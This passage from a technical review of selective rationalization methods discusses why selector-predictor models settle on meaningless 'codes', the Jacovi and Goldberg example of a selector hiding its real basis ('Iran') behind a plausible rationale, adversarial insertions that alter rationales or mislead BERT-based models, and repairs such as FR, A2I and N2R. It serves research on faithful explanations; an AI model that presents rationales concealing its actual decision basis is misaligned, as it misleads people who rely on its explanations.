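They also tested how predictable real selectors are. They trained a HardKuma model and a policy-gradient model on film-review sentences, then replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 of the replacements and judged that 91 kept the same sentiment and that the original rationale still supported the prediction in all 91. When a replacement left the model's prediction unchanged, the rationale changed in 33.5 percent of cases for HardKuma and 22.6 percent for the policy-gradient model.

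Most of these changes involved only one word. In the policy-gradient model, 78.3 percent of the changes were at the replaced word, which seems fairly harmless. HardKuma's changes are more troubling because over 70 percent were at other words, often five or more words away. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge then studied ten of a model's decisions and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, close to chance. The study is small, but it found no sign that people can learn from a handful of examples how a selector chooses words.

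### What readers take a highlight to mean

A user who sees highlighted words will probably assume more than the guarantee provides. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two natural readings. The user may take the highlight as a summary, meaning that the model first picked out the important parts and then based its decision on them, or as evidence, meaning that the model decided first and then marked the text that supports its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that RNP and similar methods cannot guarantee either reading. The selector trains on the same task as the predictor, so it may make a hidden decision first and then choose words that lead the predictor to the same decision.

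They imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It has also learned to imitate human rationales, which would not cite a country's name as a reason. It therefore chooses "negative" because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor as the rationale. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would turn the prediction positive, but a reader would think the model had made an understandable mistake about "disappointed". RNP never trains on human rationales, so its training does not push it to hide "Iran" in this particular way, but nothing in its design rules out the same behaviour.

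Someone challenging a decision might object that the model ignored an important passage, or suspect that it relied on one it should have ignored. The rationale cannot show whether either is true, because a passage left out of it may still have influenced the selector.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first makes its decision from the full text. A selector then searches for a highlight that leads the same predictor to the same decision, and the program checks that it does. The highlight is honestly presented as supporting evidence, and the model loses no accuracy. However, this method doesn't guarantee that words outside the highlight played no part in the original decision, since the predictor could have used any word in the text.

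Zheng and colleagues disagree with this proposal, although they trace the problem to the same hidden decisions in the selector. They want the rationale to come before the prediction, and they object that a classifier trained on whole sentences may respond arbitrarily to text with missing words. Jacovi and Goldberg's version partly addresses this by also training the predictor on randomly masked texts.

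### How defenders respond

Jain and colleagues claim that a rationale identifies the text the final classifier used, and they leave the question of why that text was selected as an open problem. Their claim is narrower than the one Zheng and colleagues attack.

Liu and colleagues describe RNP's aim as "data-centric", so a rationale need not explain a particular model's answer. They treat the failures that Zheng and colleagues describe as similar to the full-stop problem, in which the selector creates a link to the label that is not in the data. On this view, better training can fix the fault.

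This is a good answer to the full stop and to the first-word code. It is less clear how it applies to the selector that picks the three most positive words. "Beautiful" does go with high ratings, whatever process selected it, so the rationale may explain the data well. It still explains the decision poorly, because we don't know how the hidden classifier reached it. The two sides disagree partly because they want the rationale to explain different things.

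Jethani and colleagues propose a way to stop the predictor from learning a code. Their evaluation method, EVAL-X, trains a separate predictor on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being blanked out. Because the blanks are random, their pattern contains no information about the label. In the example of 200 reviews, this predictor would learn that a full stop leaves the label's probability at 50 percent. A related method, REAL-X, uses this kind of predictor to train the selector. In the "Iran" review, the selector would then be rewarded only for what "disappointed" indicates by itself, not for what it indicates once the selector has made a hidden decision.

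Jethani and colleagues tested the repair on synthetic data, digits and chest X-rays, not on reviews. It may work less well on long texts. If each token has an even chance of being blanked in training, a 126-token review would usually reach the predictor with between 52 and 74 tokens visible, so a 13-token rationale would be very unlike anything the predictor was trained on. Even if the repair works perfectly, it doesn't show why the selector chose those words.

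### Accuracy when someone adds distracting text

If the predictor cannot see unselected words, a selective model should be able to ignore irrelevant text. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by inserting a sentence at the start or end of each text without changing the correct answer. They compared an ordinary BERT classifier with two selective methods, VIB and SPECTRA, which used separate BERT encoders for selector and predictor. Random words and unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by about 1 or 2 percent. The harder test used sentences designed to mislead, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review.

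The table gives accuracy percentages before and after the misleading sentence, except for SQuAD, where the score is F1 on the answer.

| Dataset | Full-text BERT | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC (judging answers) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (finding answers) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
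| Beer, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

The attack lowered the selective models' scores less than the full-text model's on four of the five datasets. But the selective models often started from a lower score, and on SQuAD the full-text model still scored higher after the attack. Both selective methods scored clearly higher than the full-text model after the attack only on the beer reviews.

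The protection depends on the selector leaving out the misleading text. When Chen and colleagues inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" into hotel reviews, VIB selected the adjective 98.5 percent of the time. In beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from an inserted sentence about tea only 20.5 percent of the time. Once the selector picks the misleading word, excluding other text does harm, because the predictor receives less of the genuine review to offset it. Position also mattered on SQuAD, where VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the inserted sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

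Training on human rationales did not make VIB more robust. The model selected more of the right sentences but also more of the inserted ones, and its drop in accuracy under attack on FEVER grew from 5.2 points to 8.8. Chen and colleagues got better results with a simpler change, inserting random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalising the selector for choosing them. This raised VIB's accuracy under attack on FEVER from 82.6 to 87.0 percent.

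*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack that changes the explanation but not the prediction. It uses a model's gradients to search for short word sequences that alter the rationale when inserted into any text. In one beer review, adding "yet coincidentally first as given" left the prediction correct but produced an obviously wrong rationale. The attack needs full access to the model and inserts 25 tokens per text, so it is not subtle. It worked on all five selective methods tested, including RNP and FR, and neither BERT encoders nor training on human rationales reliably prevented it. The guarantee of exclusion still held, because the predictor read only the words in the altered rationale.

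## Why does joint training settle on the wrong words?

The selector and the predictor are both trained to minimize prediction loss, and they can achieve a low loss with meaningless words. Researchers have given four explanations for why this happens. The two networks may develop a code in which meaningless words signal the label, the predictor may adapt too quickly to bad early selections, the selector may create links to the label that are not in the data, or the objective may give too little reward for completing a partial rationale. These explanations overlap, and a fix for one problem often helps with another.

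### Codes made of colour words

Degeneration occurs when the selector and predictor settle on meaningless words that signal the label. The plainest example is a full stop, but *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports a subtler one. Yu and colleagues trained RNP on sentences about a beer's appearance, with a penalty for selecting more than 20 percent of the words or more than three separate pieces. One positive review praised "a huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam that clings to the glass), but RNP instead selected "dark-brown/black color". In a negative review of a cloudy beer that looked like swamp water, the rationale included "yellow".

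Most of these reviews begin with the beer's colour, so the selector can nearly always find a colour word and use some colours for positive reviews and others for negative ones. Yu and colleagues take this as a clue that the networks had formed a code. They also note that accuracy on held-out reviews was only 76.4 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for a classifier that read the full text. The evidence is not conclusive, since drinkers may really prefer the look of darker beers.

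A selector that uses a code leaves the real evidence behind, and the repair builds on this. Yu and colleagues add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector pays an extra penalty unless this network does clearly worse than the main predictor:

extra penalty = max(0, loss on the rationale − loss on the unselected words + h)

The researcher chooses *h*, the amount by which the loss on the rest of the text should exceed the loss on the rationale. Suppose *h* is 0.3 (the numbers here are invented). With a colour code, the loss might be 0.10 on the rationale and 0.15 on the rest, because the complement predictor can still read "huge tan head". The penalty is then 0.25. If the selector moves "huge tan head" into the rationale and the losses become 0.20 and 0.60, the penalty is zero. With this addition, the selections changed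 to "huge tan" and "thick lacing" for the first review, and "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" for the second.

Yu and colleagues prove that the selector's combined loss is lowest when the rationale is short, is sufficient for the prediction, and leaves too little information in the remaining words to predict the label. The proof describes the best possible solution, which training may not find.

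To raise accuracy, they also made the selector label-aware. An ordinary classifier first reads the full text and predicts a label, and the selector receives that label along with the text. As they acknowledge, this makes degeneration worse, because the selector only has to pass on the label it was given. The table gives their results on full beer reviews, where the task was to judge appearance. Accuracy and precision are for selections of 10 percent of the words, and recall is for 20 percent.

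| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 82.1 | 86.1 | 80.0 |
| RNP with complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| Label-aware selector | 87.1 | 68.4 | 59.6 |
| Label-aware selector with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 | 79.4 |

The label-aware selector raised accuracy almost to the 87.6 percent of a full-text classifier, but precision fell by nearly 18 points. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the model with the worst explanations in the table. The complement predictor restored most of the precision but lowered accuracy by about one point.

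On the shorter, appearance-only reviews, Yu and colleagues measured how accurately a network could predict the label from the words left out of the rationale. For the label-aware selector, accuracy was 85.8 percent, close to the 87.1 percent a classifier reached with the whole text. The rationale conveyed the label, but nearly all the evidence was outside it. Adding the complement predictor to training cut this accuracy to 73.6 percent, which is still far above chance, perhaps because a rationale averaging eight words cannot hold everything relevant in a review.

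Two people who had not worked on the method also read reviews with the rationales blanked out. They said they could not tell the verdict for 54.0 percent of reviews when the full method chose the rationales, compared with 43.5 percent for RNP. This suggests the full method's rationales included more of the evidence. It does not rule out Zheng and colleagues' objection that a code could be hidden among the useful words.

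### One encoder for both networks

In *FR*, Liu and colleagues use one encoder for both the selector and the predictor, which differ only in a small final layer, and add no third network. A separate predictor can learn that a hyphen means "negative" without changing how the selector encodes hyphens. In FR, the same encoder parameters have to serve both selection and prediction.

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that this prevents degeneration in a perfectly trained model. They call a word uninformative if adding it to any part of the text never changes the probability of the label. Their argument then runs as follows:

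1. Adding an uninformative word to a review leaves the prediction unchanged.
2. The selector's choices among the other words must therefore stay the same.
3. The encoder's vectors for those words must stay the same too.
4. An uninformative word therefore adds nothing to the encoder's running summary of the text, and all rationales made only of such words look alike to the predictor.

If they look alike, they cannot signal different labels. But steps 2 and 3 are too weak for the proof, because two different rationales can lead to the same prediction, and the selector's final layer can give a word the same selection probability for many different vectors. Liu and colleagues list the reliance on idealised models as a limitation. The argument is better read as a reason to expect some improvement than as a guarantee.

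Their experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a summary forward. With selections about as long as the human rationales, the F1 scores were:

| Dataset | RNP | FR |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 72.3 | 82.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 58.1 | 73.4 |
| Beer, palate | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 57.1 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 44.8 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 38.7 |

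FR's selections agreed better with the annotators' on all six datasets, though the gain on palate was small. Its accuracy was 4 points lower than RNP's on hotel location and 3 points lower on hotel service, so better selections did not always come with better predictions.

### A predictor that learns too fast

Training can get stuck on a code even when a better solution exists. Suppose that early in training the selector picks punctuation, and the predictor learns a punctuation code that is right 90 percent of the time, with an average loss of 0.33. The word "beautiful" would be a better clue, right 95 percent of the time, and a predictor trained on it would have a loss of 0.20. But the current predictor has rarely been trained on rationales containing "beautiful", so it gives each label a probability of 0.50. If the selector picks the word, the loss rises to 0.69.

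The selector therefore learns to avoid "beautiful", which gives the predictor even fewer chances to learn what the word means. Each network adjusts sensibly to the other, but together they stay with the worse choice of words. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this problem interlocking. Interlocking can also keep the networks on real but weak clues, so the rationale may look reasonable and still be a poor choice.

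An experiment in *FR* fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained RNP with different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves a network's parameters. The rationales usually agreed better with the annotators when the predictor learned more slowly than the selector, and agreed best when its rate was about a fifth of the selector's. A slow predictor has less time to adapt to bad early selections before the selector changes them. Slowing the predictor could be a fix in itself, but finding the right pair of rates takes a lot of manual tuning, which was one reason for sharing the encoder.

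As a fix, Yu, Zhang and colleagues propose A2R, which adds a second predictor that reads a soft version of the text, with every word present but scaled by an attention weight. "Beautiful" might have a weight of 10 percent even when the selector leaves it out, so this predictor can learn what the word means before the selector ever picks it. Training also penalises disagreement between the two predictors' label probabilities, so the predictor that sees only the rationale learns some of what the soft predictor has learned. When the soft predictor classifies a review as positive because of "beautiful" and the other predictor does not, the selector can reduce the penalty by including the word.

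Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested A2R by starting joint training with a predictor that they had deliberately skewed beforehand. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with FR and set their F1 scores beside the published ones for RNP and A2R:

| Aspect and strength of skew | RNP | A2R | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, mild | 61.5 | 69.2 | 72.8 |
| Aroma, medium | 49.3 | 51.7 | 69.6 |
| Aroma, strong | 11.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 |
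| Palate, mild | 5.5 | 45.5 | 57.7 |
| Palate, medium | 1.3 | 27.7 | 54.5 |
| Palate, strong | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 |

On palate, RNP never recovered from a skewed start. A2R partly recovered from the mild and medium skews but not from the strong one. FR scored only about 5 points lower with the strong skew than with the mild one.

The F1 columns for A2R and FR are not quite comparable, because FR's F1 follows from its precision and recall by the usual formula and A2R's does not. With a mild skew on aroma, A2R had a precision of 78.3 and a recall of 70.6, which would give an F1 of 74.3 and put it ahead of FR. The published figure of 69.2 probably comes from averaging F1 over individual reviews. The other gaps between A2R and FR are too large for this difference in calculation to reverse them.

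### Links that the selector creates

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues trace codes such as the full stop to the way the selector samples words. RNP learns how words relate to labels only from the rationales its selector picks, so uneven choices can create a pattern that is absent from the dataset. Training can then strengthen this pattern, because each update to the selector depends on both the words it picked and the label.

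In their first experiment, they trained the selector without the prediction loss, using only the length and fragmentation targets, so it selected more or less random fragments making up 10 percent of each aroma review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. To check whether the fragments contained real sentiment, they gave them to the full-text predictor. It got about 58 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

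They conclude that the first predictor had learned to treat meaningless patterns as signs of the label. The experiment shows how easily a predictor can fit worthless selections, which is how interlocking begins. It is weaker evidence that the selector had created a link to the label. The same selector chose the words in the validation reviews, so a consistent code should have carried over to them, but the predictor did much worse there. Memorising the training fragments would explain this result better. The 58 percent figure may also underestimate the sentiment in the fragments, because the full-text predictor had never been trained on such broken text.

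Their repair, A2I, produces more direct evidence. It uses the attacker, the network that automates the full-stop swap by searching for misleading selections. For two labels coded as 0 and 1, its objective is

minimise over attacker: cross-entropy(1 − Y, predictor(attacker(X)))

The predictor then trains on the attacker's selections with a different target:

minimise over predictor: cross-entropy([0.5, 0.5], predictor(attacker(X)))

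This loss is lowest when the predictor gives both labels equal probability. If the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a full stop, the loss is 1.20, and at 0.50 it is 0.69. Training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the selector and predictor, with the usual prediction loss still in place. The attacker has a length penalty but no penalty for scattered words, because meaningless patterns are often scattered.

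Real reviews mix praise with complaints, so the attacker may also find a genuine positive word in a negative review. Liu and colleagues work out where the predictor would settle. Let the selector pick "beautiful" from a share P₁ of positive reviews, and let the attacker pick it from a share P₂ of negative ones. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the two losses balance when the predictor's probability of "positive" for this word is

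1 − P₂ ÷ (2P₁ + 2P₂)

If P₁ equals or exceeds P₂, the probability is at least 0.75, so the predictor still gets the label right. If P₁ is five times P₂, the probability is 0.92.

The same formula applies to a full stop. If the selector picks one from every positive review and the attacker picks one from every negative review, the probability is 0.75, not 0.50. The repair therefore works against a code indirectly, by making its loss higher than that of a word that appears mostly in positive reviews. In a positive review, the loss would now be 0.29 for the full stop and 0.09 for "beautiful", so training would push the selector towards "beautiful".

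The attacker's success rate suggests that selectors do switch. The rate was very high against standard RNP, but A2I's extra training reduced it to around 50 percent on all three beer aspects, the rate expected from random answers. However, an attack on RNP could also succeed when the predictor hadn't learned a meaningless pattern, for example by selecting praise for the taste to flip a negative verdict on appearance. Liu and colleagues argue that training against such attacks is useful too, because it teaches the predictor to ignore other aspects of the beer.

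Adding A2I to RNP raised F1 in all nine beer comparisons, which covered three aspects at selection rates of about 10, 20 and 30 percent. The gains ranged from 0.9 points for palate at 20 percent to 9.0 for appearance at 10 percent. On the three hotel datasets, the gains were 4.6, 13.6 and 4.8 points. When Liu and colleagues added A2I to FR, F1 rose by 0.2 to 6.9 points.

All these text results come from one random seed, which fixes a network's starting parameters and the random draws in training. Liu and colleagues argue that twelve settings are enough to show that the improvement isn't luck. The consistent direction supports some real benefit, but it is weak evidence of the benefit's size. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, an overlapping group of researchers ran RNP and A2I using five seeds each, with the models selecting about 15 percent of the words. A2I's average gains on four datasets were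 only 0.3 to 1.8 points. On beer aroma, RNP's F1 had a standard deviation of 10.4 points between seeds, more than A2I's largest single-seed gain on any beer dataset.

### Too little reward for the second clue

A selector can also find some real evidence and then stop searching for more. *Breaking Free from MMI* attributes this to the mutual information objective itself. Suppose half of the reviews are positive, and a review contains two clues, such as "beautiful colour" and "lovely thick head". Each clue points to the right label 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent given the label.

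Before the predictor sees either clue, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. With one clue, 0.29 bits remain, so that clue provides 0.71 bits. With both, there are two cases:

- The clues agree 90.5 percent of the time. The label they point to is then 99.7 percent likely, which leaves 0.03 bits of uncertainty.
- The clues disagree 9.5 percent of the time. The two labels are then equally likely, which leaves 1 bit.

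The average is 0.905 × 0.03 + 0.095 × 1, or about 0.12 bits. Together the clues provide 0.88 bits, so the second one adds only 0.17. It would have provided 0.71 if the selector had found it first. A third clue of the same quality would add about 0.08.

The length target makes this worse. If the selector has to pick twelve words and six of them are already enough to predict the label, it gains little by choosing evidence over filler for the other six. The fragmentation penalty may even favour filler next to the first clue over a second clue elsewhere in the review.

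The sigmoid function that produces the predictor's probabilities has a similar effect. Its curve flattens towards 0 and 1, so once the predictor is almost certain, further evidence barely changes the output and the selector receives only a small gradient.

Liu and colleagues checked this on trained RNP predictors. They took the human rationales for beer aroma and replaced some of the words with random words from the same review. The predictor's loss fell as the share of rationale words rose, but it fell more slowly above about 60 percent. They concede that mutual information does not always show diminishing returns. Some words give more information together than separately. "Not" and "bad" can each mislead on their own, while "not bad" is mild praise.

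Their alternative, N2R, changes what the selector is trained to do. The predictor still minimises cross-entropy, but the selector's objective becomes

minimise over selector: −log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂

The predictor's encoder computes a vector, Enc(*Z*), for the rationale *Z*, and ‖Enc(*Z*)‖₂ is that vector's norm, or length. The selector looks for words that produce a long vector. The idea comes from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, which found that networks tend to produce longer vectors for inputs like those they have learned from.

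A small example from the paper shows why. A one-layer network multiplies its input by a matrix with the rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives the vector (1, 1, 1), which has length 1.73. The input (0, 0, 0, 1) gives (0, 0, 0), which has length zero. In the replacement test on beer aroma, the vector kept getting longer as the share of genuine words rose, and it grew faster near the end, where the loss was levelling off.

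A long vector shows only that the predictor responds strongly to the words, which may still be uninformative. If the predictor has already learned a punctuation code, the norm could reward punctuation, and interlocking would remain possible. Liu and colleagues argue that a network trained on uninformative noise develops only a narrow range of responses, so all inputs give short vectors. That may protect N2R early in training, but they do not test N2R with a skewed start like the one used for A2R and FR.

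They also combined the two objectives, because cross-entropy gives stronger guidance at the start and the norm does later. The table shows average F1 ± standard deviation over five seeds, using recurrent networks with about 15 percent of the words selected.

| Dataset | RNP | A2I | N2R | N2R and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 ± 2.1 | 67.1 ± 1.3 | 72.7 ± 2.1 | 75.2 |
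| Beer, aroma | 65.8 ± 10.4 | 67.6 ± 2.5 | 68.7 ± 1.1 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 ± 1.4 | 47.1 ± 1.5 | 48.6 ± 0.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 ± 0.8 | 36.5 ± 0.7 | 39.8 ± 0.6 | 40.4 |

N2R clearly leads on beer appearance and hotel cleanliness. On beer aroma and hotel service, it is ahead of A2I by 1.1 and 1.5 points, which is within the variation between seeds. The paper reports a relative improvement of 5.1 percent over A2I on hotel service, but that calculation uses the combined method's score of 49.5. N2R alone improves on A2I by 3.2 percent.

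Liu and colleagues also report that N2R beat A2R on long film reviews, with an F1 of 37.4 against 34.9. Yet A2R had higher precision (48.7 against 45.6) and slightly higher recall (31.9 against 31.7). They copied A2R's figures from another paper, where F1 must have been averaged differently, so this comparison does not show that N2R is better.

### Why accuracy does not expose the problem

Held-out accuracy can reveal that a predictor has memorised its training data, as it did with the random fragments. It is much less useful for detecting a code, because the selector can apply the same code to new reviews.

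Liu and colleagues show this in *FR* by first teaching the selector a code for the label. Before joint training, they taught it to include the first word of a review if the label was positive and leave it out if the label was negative. Once the selector did this correctly for a set share of reviews, they trained it together with a new predictor on the palate aspect of beer reviews.

| Planted code correct for at least | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | FR accuracy | FR F1 |
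|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| 65% | 83.9 | 42.7 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| 70% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

RNP's accuracy was highest in the run where its rationales were worst. FR kept most of its agreement with the annotators but lost some as the planted code became stronger, and this loss did not show in its accuracy either.

Accuracy does not reveal incomplete rationales, for a different reason. In the example with two clues, a predictor that sees one clue is right 95 percent of the time. A predictor that sees both is also right 95 percent of the time, because it has to guess whenever the clues disagree. The second clue makes the predicted probabilities more informative but does not raise expected accuracy.

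A correct label can also come from real sentiment about the wrong subject. FR correctly classified one hotel review as positive for cleanliness, but it selected a rationale about the breakfast and the friendly staff, whereas the annotator had marked a remark about a comfortable stay.

This makes it hard to choose between trained models. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues call predictive performance a poor measure of a selective method's effectiveness and rely mainly on F1 against human rationales, which new datasets usually lack. Researchers without human rationales could still test how well a network predicts the label from the unselected words, or train an attacker against the predictor, since both need only texts and labels.

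### Who measured the improvement

Most of the evidence for these repairs is F1 against human rationales, reported by the people who designed the repair, who also run many of the competing methods themselves. How they set up those methods can greatly affect the comparison. When the FR team rebuilt A2R to select individual words, it scored 57.4 on beer palate and 43.1 on hotel location, below plain RNP on both, but A2R's designers might have tuned it differently. FR, A2I and N2R also come from largely the same group of researchers, so their results are not three independent confirmations.

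F1 also cannot show whether the predictor has stopped using a code, since a rationale that matches the annotator's may still contain one. The attack success rate is a closer measure, but Liu and colleagues report it only for RNP with and without A2I. A2I also trains its predictor to resist this kind of attack, so the fall to 50 percent partly measures how well that training worked. It would be fairer to train a new attacker after the predictor is fixed, and to test FR, A2R and N2R as well.

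## Why do pretrained encoders such as BERT make selection harder?

Selective methods that use BERT as their encoder tend to predict labels well but select words badly. This is surprising because BERT has already learned a lot about language from general text. Most earlier experiments on beer reviews used GRUs (gated recurrent units), small recurrent networks that start with little more than a ready-made vector for each word. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained RNP on beer aroma with each encoder, selecting about 20 percent of the words. The BERT version got 82 percent of the labels right, compared with 78 percent for the GRU version, but it chose meaningless words much more often.

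### How large the gap is

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues tested FR, the version of RNP with a shared encoder, at a selection rate of about 10 percent. Its F1 with BERT was roughly half its F1 with GRUs. In *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023), Zhang, Wu and colleagues had earlier tested FR with BERT on beer reviews of at most 120 tokens. The table gives F1 for both sets of experiments.

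| FR's encoder | Source | Fragmentation penalty | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Liu and colleagues | yes | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 |
| BERT | Liu and colleagues | no | 26.4 | 34.8 | 30.9 |
| BERT | Zhang and colleagues | no | 23.7 | 28.0 | 22.4 |
| BERT | Zhang and colleagues | yes | 31.8 | 39.5 | 33.7 |

The BERT selections are still better than chance, since a random 10 percent of an appearance review would score about 13. But the first two rows differ in the fragmentation penalty as well as the encoder. Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty from their BERT runs to match Zhang and colleagues, who had left it out partly because they also worked with medical records, where the relevant entries may be far apart. When Zhang and colleagues restored the penalty, FR gained 8 to 12 points. The same gain would close at least a third of the gap between the first two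 rows.

The penalty also explains why published F1 scores for RNP with BERT differ. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* gives 20.0 on appearance, while *Breaking Free from MMI* gives 25.2. Both credit Zhang and colleagues, whose paper reports 20.0 in its main experiment, without the penalty, and 25.2 in an appendix experiment with it.

Adding the penalty lowered RNP's precision from 48.7 to 40.0 and raised its recall from 11.7 to 20.3. Human rationales make up 19.2 percent of these texts, so its precision and recall without the penalty suggest that RNP selected only about 5 percent of the words, although the nominal rate was 10 percent. Its low F1 without the penalty is therefore partly due to selecting so few words.

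Yuan and colleagues make a closer comparison on beer aroma. They trained GRU models on the same short reviews and compared the models' F1 scores with the BERT scores from Zhang and colleagues, this time with the penalty.

| Encoder | RNP | FR |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, one layer | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| GRU, three layers | 44.9 | 53.7 |
| BERT | 32.0 | 39.5 |

Even in this comparison, the F1 scores were calculated differently. Zhang and colleagues' scores are lower than their precision and recall imply, probably because they averaged F1 over individual reviews. Yuan and colleagues' other results follow the usual formula, which gives 36.2 for RNP and 41.7 for FR when applied to Zhang and colleagues' precision and recall. BERT is then about 6 to 12 points behind the GRUs, instead of almost 30. Yuan and colleagues also don't give the share of words that the GRU models selected in their description of the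 set-up. The evidence supports a real gap on aroma, but a much smaller one than the first table suggests.

### Sensitivity to the learning rate

Some of the remaining gap may come from poor training settings. Zhang and colleagues first trained FR at a learning rate of 0.00005, then found that lower rates improved its selections. The table gives accuracy and F1 without the fragmentation penalty.

| Learning rate | Appearance, accuracy / F1 | Aroma, accuracy / F1 | Palate, accuracy / F1 |
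|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 94.5 / 23.7 | 86.0 / 28.0 | 77.0 / 22.4 |
| 0.00001 | 90.0 / 26.3 | 81.7 / 35.4 | 80.0 / 31.8 |
| 0.000005 | 92.2 / 25.7 | 78.1 / 34.5 | 72.5 / 27.2 |

A lower learning rate raised F1 on all three aspects, by more than 9 points on palate. This fits the interlocking explanation, in which a predictor that learns too fast adapts to bad early selections. On appearance and aroma, a researcher tuning for accuracy would have chosen the learning rate with the worst F1.

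The learning rate can also change which method scores best. Zhang and colleagues' own method, causal rationalization, rewards the selector for choosing words whose removal lowers the predictor's confidence in the label. It scored 26.5 on palate, above FR's original 22.4 but below the 31.8 that FR reached at the middle learning rate.

The learning rate matters for Liu and colleagues' comparison too. They tuned it on standard RNP and report using 0.0001 for all datasets. If they also used it for BERT, it was 20 times the rate that Yuan and colleagues used for BERT's layers. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. FR's best score on aroma in the table is 35.4, and adding the 11.5 points that the penalty was worth at the original rate would still leave it below the 50.2 of a one-layer GRU.

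### A predictor that needs only a small cue

A strong predictor can also use cues that a weaker one would miss. Zhang and colleagues planted such a cue by adding a comma or a full stop to the start of each training and validation review. Positive reviews got a comma and negative ones a full stop 80 percent of the time. They left the test reviews unchanged. The table shows how often BERT-based selectors picked the planted mark in the validation reviews.

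| Method | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| A2R | 60.7% | 39.7% |
| FR | 41.2% | 11.6% |
| Causal rationalization | 37.9% | 3.0% |

When trained on the original reviews, RNP predicted aroma correctly 82.4 percent of the time, so a comma that indicated the correct label 80 percent of the time was almost as useful as the words the model would otherwise have selected. The experiment shows that a BERT-based selector readily picks up meaningless cues, but not that BERT is worse than a GRU in this respect, because no GRU was tested in the same way.

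Yuan and colleagues do compare the two encoders, by counting reviews in which RNP predicts the right label from a nearly useless rationale. A review counts as a failure if three conditions hold:

- The prediction is correct.
- The overlap with the human rationale is at or below a threshold, set at 20 or 30 percent.
- Punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions make up at least a given share of the selection, set at 30, 40 or 50 percent.

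The reported failure rate is significantly higher for BERT than for the GRU. BERT's rate depends heavily on the thresholds, from 12.4 percent under the strictest to 69.8 percent under the loosest. The loosest are too generous. The human rationale for the Pilsner review, "pours a rather crisp yellow almost orange with a thin head", has 12 tokens with its full stop, and four of them are articles, prepositions or punctuation, so a third of a good rationale would count as meaningless. The overlap condition is also unclear, since the text describes it as precision but the formula computes recall.

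In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained a GRU classifier and a BERT classifier to judge appearance, matched them for F1 on that task, and then tested both on aroma and palate. BERT did better on the aspects it had not been trained on. They conclude that misleading correlations between aspects affect BERT more strongly.

Their own example suggests a different reading. In a review that praises the beer's looks and criticises its smell and feel, BERT correctly predicted a positive verdict on appearance and negative verdicts on the other two, while the GRU predicted positive verdicts on all three. A classifier that relied on the correlation between aspects would have made the GRU's mistake. BERT seems to be better at recognising praise and criticism of any kind. That could still harm selection, because a predictor that recognises the sentiment of comments about smell can use them to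 guess the verdict on appearance, and training then pushes the selector less strongly towards the right passage.

### Word vectors that become too similar

BERT is a transformer, a network in which every layer updates each word's vector with information from all the other words. Yuan and colleagues argue that selection is harder mainly because, by the last layer, the vectors in a text have become so similar that the selector can hardly tell a relevant word from an irrelevant one. They call this token homogeneity. It is separate from leakage, in which a selected word's vector carries information about unselected words to the predictor.

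They measure it by how widely the vectors in a text are spread. For each position in the vectors, they compute the variance across words, then add up the variances. Suppose three words have the vectors (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). Each position has a variance of 1, so the total is 2. If a later layer turns them into (2.1, 1.9), (2, 2) and (1.9, 2.1), the total falls to 0.02.

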